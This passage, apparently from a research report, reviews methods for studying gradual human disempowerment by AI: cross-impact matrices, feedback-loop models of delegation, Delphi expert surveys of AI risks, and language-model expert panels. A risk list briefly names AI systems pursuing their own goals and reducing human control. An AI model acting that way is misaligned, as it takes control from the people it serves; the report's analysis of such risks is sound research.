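Random shocks can change the scores in a matrix, but they can't add a factor that the experts left out. Ross says missing factors are outside the scope of his paper. In the invented country, no factor represents competition from abroad, which was the strongest reply to Jedlička's argument that people would resist. Suppose an analyst adds it as a constant pressure that favours AI work by 2. AI work then beats human work even when citizens have strong leverage, so the all-human state disappears. The only consistent combination left is the disempowered one if k is 1, or the hopeful 2045 if k is 3, in which the opposition stays organised and citizens keep their leverage.

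Leaving out competition made a return to human work look possible. Adding it rules out that return, but shows that a strong opposition could still preserve citizens' influence. A government that saw only the first matrix might try to protect jobs, while one that saw the second might focus on protecting the opposition. The people who choose the factors therefore strongly influence the resulting advice. As a precaution, the clerks' union and the AI companies could each add a factor before anyone scores the matrix.

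Setting the scope of a study can have the same effect. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) used morphological analysis to develop ten scenarios for human civilisation in 1,000 years, as a guide to what signs of alien technology astronomers might look for. They excluded futures in which humanity has died out at the start, which was sensible for their purpose. Humans therefore survive in all ten scenarios, but this is no evidence that they will. Haqq-Misra and colleagues stress that they make no claim about how likely any of the ten is.

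Some CIB users try to estimate likelihoods from a matrix. They run succession from every possible starting combination and count how many end in each consistent scenario. This count is called the scenario's weight. In *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, Zhao (2023) proposes linking the scenarios with the highest weight in successive periods to find the most probable path. But he acknowledges that in a fully symmetrical matrix the best and worst scenarios have equal weight, so the path could jump between them from one period to the next.

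The three-factor version of the invented country is an example of this. If a tied factor keeps its current state, four of the eight starting combinations lead to the all-human state and four to the disempowered one. The split is even because each score changes sign for the opposite state. That rule was chosen because it made the matrix convenient to write, so the even split doesn't mean the country has a 50 percent chance of disempowerment.

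Consistency is better evidence about whether a society would stay in a condition than about whether it would get there. A country might have only a small chance of becoming disempowered but be unable to recover if it did, because the losses of work, taxes and leverage would reinforce each other. It could also spend many years in an inconsistent combination while moving to another condition. In Ross's simulations with a strong disturbance in 2030, an average of 43 percent of the periods were inconsistent, partly because he limited how far the factors could adjust in each period. In the invented country, the clerks' union might still have enough power to change the outcome during those years of transition.

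## Mapping feedback loops

A cross-impact balance can show which conditions would last, but not how quickly a country approaches them or what might slow it down. To study that, analysts map the feedback between factors. They start with a causal loop diagram, in which arrows show which variables affect which others, and may turn it into a simulation if they can quantify those effects.

Each arrow is marked positive if the two variables it links change in the same direction and negative if they change in opposite directions, as *Identifying leverage points to sustain community-engaged research infrastructure in academic systems* explains. "Positive" does not mean good. For example, the link between AI work and job loss is positive because they rise together.

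A loop is a chain of arrows that leads back to its starting point. It is reinforcing if it has an even number of negative links (including none) and balancing if it has an odd number. Each negative link reverses the direction of a change, and two reversals cancel out, so an increase comes back as a further increase in a reinforcing loop and as a decrease in a balancing one.

The invented country has at least one loop of each kind:

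- In the leverage loop, more AI work makes the state less dependent on workers (−), which reduces their leverage (+), which weakens the rules protecting human work (+), which allows more AI work (−). It has two negative links, so it is reinforcing.
- In the backlash loop, more AI work causes more job loss (+), which increases opposition (+), which leads to stronger rules (+), which reduce AI work (−). It has one negative link, so it is balancing.

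Counting words like "less" and "weaker" can give the wrong number of negative links. In the leverage loop, the link between dependence and leverage is positive because they fall together. The loop can also run the other way. If parliament strengthens the rules, AI does less work, the state needs its workers more, and they gain leverage to demand even stronger rules.

Analysts also mark delays on the arrows. If the clerks take five years to organise and parliament takes three more to pass a law, a law responding to the job losses of 2030 will pass in 2038, when it may be too weak for an economy that has kept automating. Delays can also make a balancing loop overshoot. If parliament keeps tightening the rules after AI work has begun to fall, ministries may run short of staff and demand exemptions, which starts the cycle again.

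### From arrows to numbers

The American engineer Jay Forrester developed system dynamics in the 1950s to simulate feedback in companies. In its models, a stock is a quantity that builds up or drains away, such as the number of employed clerks. Flows, such as ministries' hiring and dismissal of clerks, change the stock, and rates determine the size of the flows. A diagram becomes a simulation once someone writes an equation for every flow and chooses a starting value for every stock.

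A minimal model of the invented country has one stock, the share x of decisions that people have delegated to AI. Each year it grows by r·x(1−x). Delegation spreads faster when more offices have tried it, hence the x, and slows down when few decisions are left to delegate, hence the (1−x). People also push back and reclaim b·x² of the decisions each year:

dx/dt = r·x(1−x) − b·x²

The share stops changing when the two flows are equal, at x = r/(r+b). With r = 0.3, this level is 100 percent if b is 0, 75 percent if b is 0.1, and 50 percent if b is 0.3. The table shows the path to each level if AI makes 1 percent of decisions in 2026.

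| Pushback (b) | 2031 | 2036 | 2045 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 17% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 4.3% | 16% | 60% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 4.2% | 15% | 43% | 50% |

The diagram is the same whether b is 0.1 or 0.3, so the signs alone can't show how far delegation will go. Early data can't show it either, because in 2031 the three paths differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point, which no statistical office could measure. By the time the paths have clearly separated, the country has already delegated a large part of its decisions.

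The form of the pushback matters as much as its size. If people reclaim a fixed 30 percent of delegated decisions each year, the pushback is 0.3·x instead of 0.3·x², and delegation eventually falls to zero instead of settling at 50 percent. If pushback weakens as people lose leverage, so that b is 0.3·(1−x), delegation slowly rises to 100 percent. More delegation then provokes more pushback until x reaches two-thirds, after which the link changes sign and more delegation leads to less pushback. The clerks' union loses leverage in this way, so its strike matters in 2030 but hardly at all in 2044.

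A high x is also different from disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a pathway of gradual delegation but notes that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. Citizens who delegate 75 percent of decisions might still control the ones that matter most to them.

### Published models

Researchers have published few models of this kind for AI's effects on society. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) makes harmful feedback loops one of three classes of structural AI risk and proposes mapping and simulating them. But only a handful of the hundreds of papers listed in the *Conference Proceedings* of the International System Dynamics Conference (2025) have titles about AI's effects on society. Many more are about using AI to build models.

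Most published diagrams take their links from the literature and expert opinion. *Artificial intelligence and the transformation of higher education institutions* (2024) draws on the literature and the researchers' own expertise, followed by feedback from other experts. *Societal Change in the Age of AI*, which covers inequality, security risks and gaps in governance, combines a literature review with six expert consultations. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) also interviewed six people for *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which describes how environmental harms spread through feedback, but they state that the interviews are illustrations, not empirical evidence. Stakeholders can also score the links, as they did for the ethical risks of generative AI in *Navigating ethical minefields* (Jonnala, Thomas and Mishra, 2025). *A Systems Lens on AI‑Driven Job Redesign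 and Early‑Career Adaptation* goes a little further by presenting its loops alongside charts of historical data on technology workers aged 24 to 26. Such charts can show that careers diverged, but several sets of loops could explain why.

Simulations are rarer. *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand* (Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues, 2024) presents an early one with four stocks: the population, the number of people with too little work, the rate at which people enter that group, and the ratio of capital to labour. The model is based on Australian data, in which the capital-to-labour ratio had risen by 1.8 percent a year. If AI raised that growth rate to 7 percent, about twice as many people would have too little work in 2050 as in the baseline, and consumption per person would be about 21 percent lower, even though AI made some goods cheaper. If AI took over roughly a quarter of current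 work, the economy would have to create jobs at almost eleven times the usual rate to keep consumption from falling below the baseline over twenty years.

Occhipinti and colleagues varied the uncertain parameters 200 times, and the increase in people with too little work ranged from 71 to 138 percent. They caution that this range is not a confidence interval. They wanted to show that a dangerous threshold could plausibly exist, not to locate it, and left testing the model's predictions to later studies.

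The paper warns of a self-reinforcing recession, in which job losses reduce spending and lower spending costs more jobs. But in the equations in its methods section, job losses reduce income and spending, while spending has no effect on jobs. The threshold in the results is the point at which consumption falls below its baseline, which can happen without any feedback.

In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) present a theoretical model of a feedback loop in a local service economy, where workers at one firm spend their wages at others. When a firm automates, its former workers spend less, which gives other firms more reason to automate too. Falling wages counteract this but generally do not cancel it out. In the model, the same initial pattern of employment can lead to either a cascade of automation or a recovery, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects later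 firms to do. Even someone who knew every arrow and number in a diagram of the loop might therefore be unable to predict which way the economy would go.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) is easier to test. Its calibrated simulations can produce a severe fall in demand, but also a mild outcome if new kinds of work appear quickly or institutions adapt. It lists indicators to watch, including wages in exposed jobs and the price of credit to exposed borrowers. According to the paper, a crisis of the size it modelled is unlikely if the warning signs remain weak through 2028 and signs of the competing mechanisms are strong.

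These models are mainly about jobs and spending. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, a project from the 2026 AI Safety Camp (a part-time research programme), centres on politics. It has a backlash loop, in which harm from AI angers the public and leads to regulation, and a reinforcing loop, in which AI profits pay for lobbying against regulation. The team wrote down causal stories, looked for research that supported or contradicted them, and then turned the stories into equations. They have not yet varied the parameters systematically, which they call the natural next step.

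The team also built a smaller model of a capacity that reinforces its own growth and a limiter that responds to it. In a simple version, capacity grows each year by a times the gap between the two, and the limiter grows by k times the same gap. The gap then changes by (a − k) times its size. If a is 0.3 and k is 0.2, the gap widens by 10 percent a year and capacity grows without end. If k is 0.4, the gap closes and capacity levels off. The delegation equation also sets a balancing loop against a reinforcing one, but there any pushback, however weak, keeps the final level below 100 percent.

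### Models of delegation and skill

Other recent papers model how people come to rely on AI. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes a loop in which delegation reduces practice, less practice reduces ability, and lower ability leads to more delegation. Two of its links are negative, so the loop is reinforcing. The paper presents it as theory.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a similar loop with equations. If people always delegate the same amount, their skill settles at a single level. If they adjust how much they delegate in response to results, their skill can settle at either a high or a low level, depending on the starting point. More capable AI enlarges the range of starting points that lead to low skill, even though its help seems useful for longer. The delegation equation, by contrast, leads to the same level from every starting point above zero for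 any given r and b.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) adds that the loss can be irreversible. In its model, people learn in proportion to the skill they still have and the share of tasks they still do. Once their skill has fallen to zero, they cannot relearn it, even if the AI is taken away. A ministry that has lost its last experienced clerk would be in roughly this position, although it could perhaps hire one from abroad.

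These models are deliberately simple, and *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* does not claim to be calibrated to human behaviour. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), people either follow the AI's advice or do what they would have done anyway, and their reliance grows with use and fades with disuse. The paper calls its equation a caricature and notes that it omits, for example, that a driver who receives an unexpected direction may guess there is traffic ahead and choose a third route.

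### What a diagram can prove

The best argument for drawing loops is that they make omissions visible. A reader can enjoy a long story of decline without noticing that nothing in it counteracts the decline, which was Jedlička's complaint, but the omission is hard to miss in a diagram that contains only reinforcing loops. Some other causal diagrams can't represent feedback. Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that causal Bayesian networks don't allow arrows to lead back to where they started. He also uses diagrams to set out rival political beliefs about where bias comes from, so that people can see which link they disagree on.

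Writing equations exposes further gaps. The AI Safety Camp team report that assumptions they had never examined became uncomfortable as soon as they had to calculate with them. This was the opposite of the objection they expected from critics, that precise numbers make vague ideas look settled. Their experience may hold for people who build a model, but someone who sees only the finished graph has not had to calculate with its assumptions.

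The main argument against diagrams is that anyone can draw any arrow. *Systemic Erosion in Advanced Economies*, a post on a European Union community platform, contains a loop in which automation reduces wages, lower wages reduce demand, and firms respond to falling demand by automating more. Two links are negative, so the loop is reinforcing. But firms with falling sales might instead cut their investment in AI. The link from demand to automation would then be positive, and the same three variables would form a balancing loop. Both reactions are believable and probably occur in some firms, so the diagram's conclusion depends on the sign its author chose for that link.

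Asking more people doesn't fully solve this problem. *Exploring and Mapping Expert Views on the Mechanisms Contributing to Patients’ Demand*, a Dutch health study, describes a causal loop diagram as a picture of the participants' combined mental models. If twelve experts share a mistaken belief about how voters respond to job losses, their diagram will contain it.

System dynamics modellers have standard tests for such errors, and the delegation equation passes some of them. Its units are consistent, since both flows are shares of decisions per year. Removing the pushback raises the final level to 100 percent, which confirms that the balancing loop limits delegation in the model. The equation does worse on boundary adequacy, the test of whether a model includes what matters for its purpose. It leaves out foreign competition, for example, which could increase r whenever a rival country delegates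 more.

It also fails an extreme-conditions test, which sets a variable to its limit to check whether the result makes sense. At x = 1, AI makes every decision, and the pushback b·x² is at its strongest. But people would then have the least practice at making decisions and, if the leverage loop is right, the least power to reclaim them. *The enrichment paradox* handles this case better because people in its model can lose the ability to recover. A modeller could fix the delegation equation by making b fall as x rises, though the final level would then depend heavily on how fast b fell.

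The AI Safety Camp team checked its model partly against intuition, reconsidering the logic behind any outcome that seemed implausible. This is a reasonable way to find mistakes, but Derbyshire and colleagues suggest that people tend to judge plausibility by the past. A modeller who discards every unfamiliar result may discard a correct simulation of gradual disempowerment along with the faulty ones.

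The most demanding test of a model is whether it reproduces past data that its builders did not use to set the parameters. This test is of limited use here because the three paths in the delegation table are almost identical for years, so all of them would fit the early data. The data may also be hard to interpret. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems learn from human behaviour that earlier AI advice has shaped, and questions whether an AI-free baseline still exists. Without one, a statistician can't easily tell whether people are delegating more because they want to or because AI advice has led them to. For the next few years, any value of b will have to come mostly from judgement.

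## Asking experts about diffuse risks

Nobody can yet measure how strongly people in the invented country will push back against delegation, so an analyst has to rely on judgement. A single expert may be wrong in ways nobody else would notice. A committee may do little better, because the most senior member often speaks first and the others defer. Expert elicitation covers procedures that collect several people's judgements while limiting such effects.

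### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

Researchers at RAND developed the best-known procedure, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions and background material. In the first round, each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments, and the experts may revise their answers in the second round. Further rounds follow until the answers settle or the planned number is complete. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) says a three-round study usually takes three to four months.

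Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous professor, and lets the professor change her mind without losing face. Having experts answer alone first prevents one person's estimate from setting the range for everyone else. The feedback spreads facts that only some experts knew, and exposes disagreements that come only from defining a word differently, for example if one expert takes "leverage" to mean votes and another strikes.

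Suppose five experts estimate the chance that the invented country will reach the disempowered end state by 2045. Their first answers are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 60 percent. The expert who said 60, a former head of a benefits office, explains that ministries have already stopped training backup staff. In the second round, the answers are 10, 15, 20, 25 and 40 percent. The gap between the highest and lowest has shrunk from 55 percentage points to 30, and the median has risen from 15 to 20 percent, but the mean is still 22 percent.

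Anonymity prevents the others from questioning the former manager directly. The IDEA protocol, which Australian researchers developed, allows them to. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert looks into the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The group then compares and discusses the answers with a facilitator, in a meeting or online. Afterwards each expert makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these, usually by averaging. The experts don't have to agree. A confident speaker can still sway the discussion, but anyone who disagrees can say so in their final answer.

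Delphi and IDEA studies usually give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke instead proposed weighting experts by how well they answer test questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time. Cooke's method scores how well these ranges and middle values match the true answers (calibration) and how narrow the ranges are (information). An expert's weight is proportional to the product:

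weight ∝ calibration × information

The analyst can give zero weight to experts whose calibration is too poor. The weighting also has to favor narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the true value by giving a range too wide to be useful.

For example, two experts on the invented country's finances each answer twenty test questions. The first expert's ranges contain 18 of the true answers, as they should. The second expert's ranges are narrower but contain only eight, so the first expert receives, say, 80 percent of the weight. If the first expert gives a 10 percent chance that AI profits will supply over half of public revenue in 2045, and the second gives a 50 percent chance, the weighted average is 18 percent. Equal weights would give 30 percent.

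Weighting experts by their scores on test questions is an improvement only if skill on those questions carries over to the real one. The analyst could write test questions about last year's tax receipts or the number of clerks' posts that a neighbouring country has cut. Nobody yet knows how much influence citizens will keep once they have lost those posts. Experts who recognise the limits of their knowledge about taxes may also do so about politics, so the weights could still help, but an analyst would have trouble checking this.

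### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Koessler and Schuett favoured the Delphi technique for AI companies partly because experts can take part remotely and anonymously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues have since used it for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, asking about 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems pursuing their own goals.

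For each risk within their expertise, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. If an expert gave the levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points, their mean severity estimate would be 3.15 out of 5 and their probability of catastrophe would be 15 percent. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to rights, democracy or privacy.

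The panellists did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no further measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. In the later rounds, panellists saw charts of the group's answers and other people's anonymous comments before deciding whether to revise their own answers. The table gives the mean probability of catastrophic harm for the four risks with the highest mean severity.

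| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Power centralisation is the concentration of power and resources among those who own or control powerful AI. Competitive dynamics are races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. Inequality and unemployment, another slow-moving risk, had an 11 percent probability of catastrophic harm with mitigations. Loss of human agency, the category closest to gradual disempowerment, occurs when people delegate key decisions to AI or AI systems make decisions that reduce human control. With mitigations, all 24 risks stayed at 5 percent or more, and loss of human agency was not among the five that stayed above 10 percent, so its probability was between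 5 and 10 percent.

Mitigations reduced the probability for competitive dynamics by more than half, but for power centralisation by only about two-fifths. Power centralisation started higher, so its smaller fall can't be explained by Saeri and colleagues' caution that risks with higher starting values have more room to fall. The panellists may have considered it harder to fix. One argued that the companies developing AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits, so technical measures alone would do little to reverse the concentration of power.

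In a separate question, all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5 percent. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference. People with no expertise in overreliance also answered this question, and may have chosen that risk because it is familiar. The experts may also have worried about harms that the severity scale doesn't fully capture. If so, the scale will tend to understate slow losses of influence as well.

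### What the percentages mean

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, and damage to privacy and to democratic norms, but loss of influence is not one of them. Suppose the invented country still holds fair elections in 2045, but no election can reverse a major government decision. One expert might reasonably call this a breakdown of democratic institutions, which the scale treats as "severe", one level below "catastrophic". Another might just as reasonably find nothing on the scale that fits.

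The scale also treats very different harms as equal. It puts "authoritarian lock-in", in which a regime can no longer be removed, at the same level as a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers, each earning $100,000, were out of work for a year, that would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. An 18 percent chance of a catastrophe could therefore mean an 18 percent chance of permanent dictatorship or of a costly but temporary disruption.

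The panellists' comments show that they had different harms in mind. On loss of human agency, one gave catastrophe a 10 percent probability, citing gradual disempowerment and the locking in of today's values. Another, who gave severe harm a 10 percent probability, wrote mostly about suicides among people who depend on AI for emotional support. On power centralisation, one panellist justified an estimate of severe harm by describing large companies driving valuable start-ups out of business. Comments on scams and cyberattacks put the threshold for catastrophe at $20 billion, a fifth of the figure in the scale. If such answers are averaged, it is hard to say which event the resulting probability refers to.

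An average can also hide disagreement. If 64 experts give a catastrophe a 5 percent chance and 16 give it a 70 percent chance, the mean is 18 percent, a figure no expert gave, and the median is 5 percent. Saeri and colleagues report that, on severity, experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Their study set a formal standard for consensus on who was vulnerable and who was responsible, but not on severity, for which it reports the averaged distributions.

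Saeri and colleagues state that the mean estimates summarise experts' beliefs and are not calibrated to real-world frequencies. They describe 10 percent as a reference level for comparing risks, but they also argue that many risk-governance frameworks would find a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable, which treats the figure as a real probability. MIT's web page on the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, omits the caution from its headline, which states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophic outcomes. The study supports only the weaker claim that these experts, on average, believed this.

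The choice of experts may have raised the figures. Some panellists nominated themselves, and people who worry about AI are probably more willing to spend three rounds answering questions about its dangers. Panellists also rated only subjects in which they claimed expertise, and specialists may be especially worried about their own subjects. Eighty people claimed expertise in power centralisation and 127 in loss of human agency, so the figure of 272 overstates the number of judgements behind each estimate. The 95 percent interval for power centralisation, from 12.1 to 24.8 percent, reflects only variation among the experts who answered and does not allow for an error that most of them share.

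### Five years for a slow risk

Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon so that experts could draw on visible trends. They considered ten to fifteen years, but thought this would add a lot of uncertainty without making the results clearly more useful for decisions. Five years makes sense for fraud or cyberattacks, but the harm from a slow risk may come after the period ends, even if its cause is already well under way.

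Asking experts about a short horizon can be badly misleading. In the delegation model of the invented country, AI makes about 4 percent of decisions in 2031 whether its share eventually settles at 50 percent or reaches 100 percent. Experts asked in 2026 about harm by 2031 could correctly answer "negligible" in both cases. Conversely, an expert who sees a substantial chance of catastrophe by 2030 is probably picturing something faster than gradual disempowerment, such as one company gaining control of an important market.

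A panellist who named loss of agency as a top concern suggested a way around this problem. The worst outcomes might come later, but all the chances to prevent them might fall within the next five years. An analyst could therefore ask about early steps that are hard to reverse instead of about harm. In the invented country, the analyst would ask how likely ministries are to dismiss their last backup staff by 2031. Experts can use visible trends to answer this, and conditional trees can then connect their answers to the more distant outcome.

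### Learning or conformity

When experts' answers in a Delphi study converge, the experts may have learned from each other or merely conformed. In the invented panel, the former benefits manager lowered her estimate from 60 to 40 percent. A colleague may have told her about a law that protects some posts, or she may have grown tired of being the outlier. Anonymity protects her from disapproval, but she can still see how far her estimate is from the others.

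In the comments that Saeri and colleagues published, some panellists were persuaded by other experts and some were not. One decided that organisations deploying AI were primarily responsible for pollution of the information ecosystem, because other experts' input had clarified where the problem arises. Another, who rated every group as highly vulnerable to false information, accepted that this might not be the consensus view but kept the rating. Such comments show that some people changed their minds for a reason, but not how many followed the group without one. The later questionnaires also came with each person's earlier answers filled in, which made it easier to resist the group but also easier to ignore a good argument.

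Answers can converge because people drop out, even if nobody changes their mind. Only 214 of the 272 experts, or 79 percent, completed all three rounds. If the former manager leaves the invented panel after the first round and the other four repeat their answers, the gap between the highest and lowest answers falls from 55 percentage points to 15, and the mean falls from 22 to 12.5 percent. To rule this out, an analyst should compare rounds using only people who took part in all of them.

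An experiment could help separate learning from conformity. Researchers would show half of a panel only the other experts' numerical estimates, and the other half only their reasons. If the people who saw only estimates converged as much as those who saw only reasons, arguments probably did not drive the convergence. Following the estimates can still be sensible, because disagreement from other competent people is evidence. But it does harm when the others share a mistake, because the one person who avoided it may give up a correct answer.

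### Experts' record on AI

Experts' judgement about AI can be checked against their past forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that included subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate forecasting. In July 2025, AI systems earned gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to the institute's later review, the superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Both groups also underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks.

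The experts were more accurate about the Olympiad, but this doesn't show that their estimates of harm are better. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Someone who expects rapid change will forecast AI capabilities well if progress is fast, but may overestimate the harm by forgetting that voters, courts and firms also respond.

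For the invented country, an expert might correctly forecast that AI will do 15 percent of the work in 2035 and still be wrong about whether the clerks' union can organise. Underestimating AI's progress would make the forecast of disempowerment too low, while underestimating opposition would make it too high. An expert's record of forecasting benchmarks can reveal only the first error. The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts repeatedly and should provide a longer record, but it can score them only on questions that eventually have an answer, and there is no agreed way to determine whether a society has lost its influence.

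Comparing Saeri and colleagues' figures with other forecasts doesn't show whether the figures are accurate either. Forecasters in the tournaments they cite put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35 percent, but one tournament defined catastrophe as 800 million deaths rather than one million. Saeri and colleagues also describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". By that standard, an estimate of 10 percent is consistent with a forecast of 1 percent, though a government might respond very differently to the two.

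### Panels of language models

Delphi studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to replace the experts with language models. Lorenz and Fritz gave one model five expert personas, showed each the same evidence, and asked each for an estimate with reasons. Another instance of the model acted as mediator and summarised the arguments without attributing them. The personas then revised their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz can repeat a study whenever the evidence changes, or remove one piece of evidence to see whether it affected the estimates.

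The researchers first tested the method on numbers they could check. The panels estimated how often an AI agent had succeeded on a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. With the two strongest models, the correlation between estimates and true success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was about 5 percentage points. Most of this accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the models were evidently using relevant information. But each panel made only one round of estimates in these tests, so the results don't show whether exchanging arguments improves the estimates. The ranges that panellists gave contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, and Cooke's method would have given many of the panellists less weight for this.

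Lorenz and Fritz then used simulated panels to repeat three studies done by human experts, two on cybersecurity and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. They differed most on long-range projections and open-ended counts, where every panel was least certain. Estimates about the invented country in 2045 would be long-range projections.

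Models can agree closely with human experts and still be wrong, because they learn from text that experts have written and can inherit their mistakes. For example, human experts might put the chance of disempowerment at 15 percent and models might put it at 16 when the true chance is 40. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat agreement only as supporting evidence. They give more weight to whether estimates are accurate where someone can check them and whether they change appropriately in response to new information.

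Language models may not even agree with the experts they replace. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026), researchers had several models stand in for six security experts in a survey. The models' answers had little in common with the experts' or with each other's. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves, so there was no single expert opinion for the models to match.

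Giving a model several personas may add little variety. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) compared how models with different personas labelled text. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, one model playing different experts agreed with itself at about 0.68 to 0.90, while different models playing the same expert agreed at only 0.48 to 0.64, so the choice of model mattered more than the persona. This supports the earlier worry about Ross and Ross's simulated workshop, in which a single model played all five experts. The study also had models debate 336 passages on which two human experts had first disagreed and then reached a consensus. The models saw the experts' original labels but reached the same consensus only about half the time.

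Simulated groups may also agree too readily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle, replacing each person with an AI agent that started from the same answer. In a follow-up analysis of 98 of the groups, the agents reached full consensus more often than the people, by 34 percentage points with an ordinary chat model and 44 with a reasoning model. The agents' consensus did not track whether the group was right. About a fifth of the people had never posted a message, while the agents almost always did, but a similar gap remained when Shao compared groups with matching levels of participation. The size of the gap could differ for Delphi questions, which may not have a correct answer. Still, an analyst should not treat agreement among simulated experts as evidence that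 they are right.

A better use for simulated panels is to test questions before human experts see them. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of ransomware attacks, their models' estimates differed systematically from the human ones. They read the models' reasons and traced the gap to an ambiguity in the question's conditions. They then reworded the instructions, ran the panel again and got consistent estimates. An analyst could do the same with a question about whether citizens of the invented country will have "weak leverage" in 2045. If some simulated experts write about elections and others about strikes, she can fix the wording in an afternoon instead of discovering the problem after three months of work.

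## Turning slow trends into forecasting questions

Clear wording gets experts to answer the same question, but finding out who was right requires a resolvable question, meaning one that will be settled by a fixed date using a named source and written rules. "Will citizens of the invented country lose leverage over their government?" is not resolvable, because two people in 2045 could agree on every fact and still answer it differently.

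A resolvable question needs a measure, a source, a threshold, a date and a rule, set in advance, for doubtful cases. The table lists these for three invented questions, each meant to capture a loss of leverage by 2035.

| | Automated decisions | Successful appeals | Felt influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of benefit claims decided without an official's review | Share of citizens' appeals against ministries that change the decision | Share of adults who agree that people like them have a say in what the government does |
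| Source | Welfare ministry's annual report | Court statistics | National election survey |
| Threshold | Over 50% | Under 10% (30% in 2026) | Under 20% (40% in 2026) |
| Date | 2035 | 2035 | 2035 |
| Doubtful cases | A review of less than a minute does not count | If the courts redefine "appeal", the state auditor applies the 2026 definition | If the wording changes, the question is void |

The question on automated decisions measures AI use, which may rise without citizens losing control over their government. For example, people whose claims a machine approves in a day may still be able to vote out the minister who bought it. The question is also easy to game, since a ministry that wants to look careful can tell its officials to keep each file open for 61 seconds.

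The success rate of appeals measures influence more directly, because a successful appeal forces a ministry to back down. But the rate could fall simply because AI makes fewer mistakes, so the appeals that reach court are weaker. It could also stay high because a government that wants to avoid alarm gives way over parking fines, even while it wins every case about its own powers.

Surveying citizens directly measures how much influence they believe they have. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help states and companies shape opinion, so people might feel influential only because they have been persuaded that they are. An unpopular government could push the figure below 20 percent even while elections work well. The rule for doubtful cases is also harsh, because a change in the survey's wording in 2034 would leave everyone who has been forecasting since 2026 without an answer.

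A statistical office may change a survey's wording for good reasons. In November 2025, the US Census Bureau broadened the question about AI in its survey of firms. More firms can answer yes to a broader question even if none has changed how it uses AI, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Suppose 10 percent of firms say yes to an old wording and 16 percent say yes to a new one in the same month. A forecasting question with a threshold of 15 percent would resolve "yes" only because the wording changed. The office can prevent this by asking part of its sample each wording for a while, so that forecasters can convert one series into the other. If it doesn't, the forecasting question needs a rule like the one for appeals, and an auditor with access to the underlying records.

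None of the three questions measures whether an election can reverse a major decision, which was the backcast's criterion for weak leverage. Requiring both a rise in automation and a fall in successful appeals would at least rule out some false alarms, but it would also make a "yes" less likely and add wording that people could dispute.

### Conditional trees

A well-written question can still be a poor guide to the outcome people care about. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding informative questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute tried out from May 2022 to October 2023. The "ultimate question" was whether AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100.

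The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. In about an hour, each interviewee gave a probability for the ultimate question and then named events along the way, usually in 2030, 2050 and 2070, that would change that probability a lot. Each event had to be at least 10 percent likely. The interviewee also estimated the probability of extinction if the event happened. The result is a conditional tree, in which each branch shows how the forecast changes after an event.

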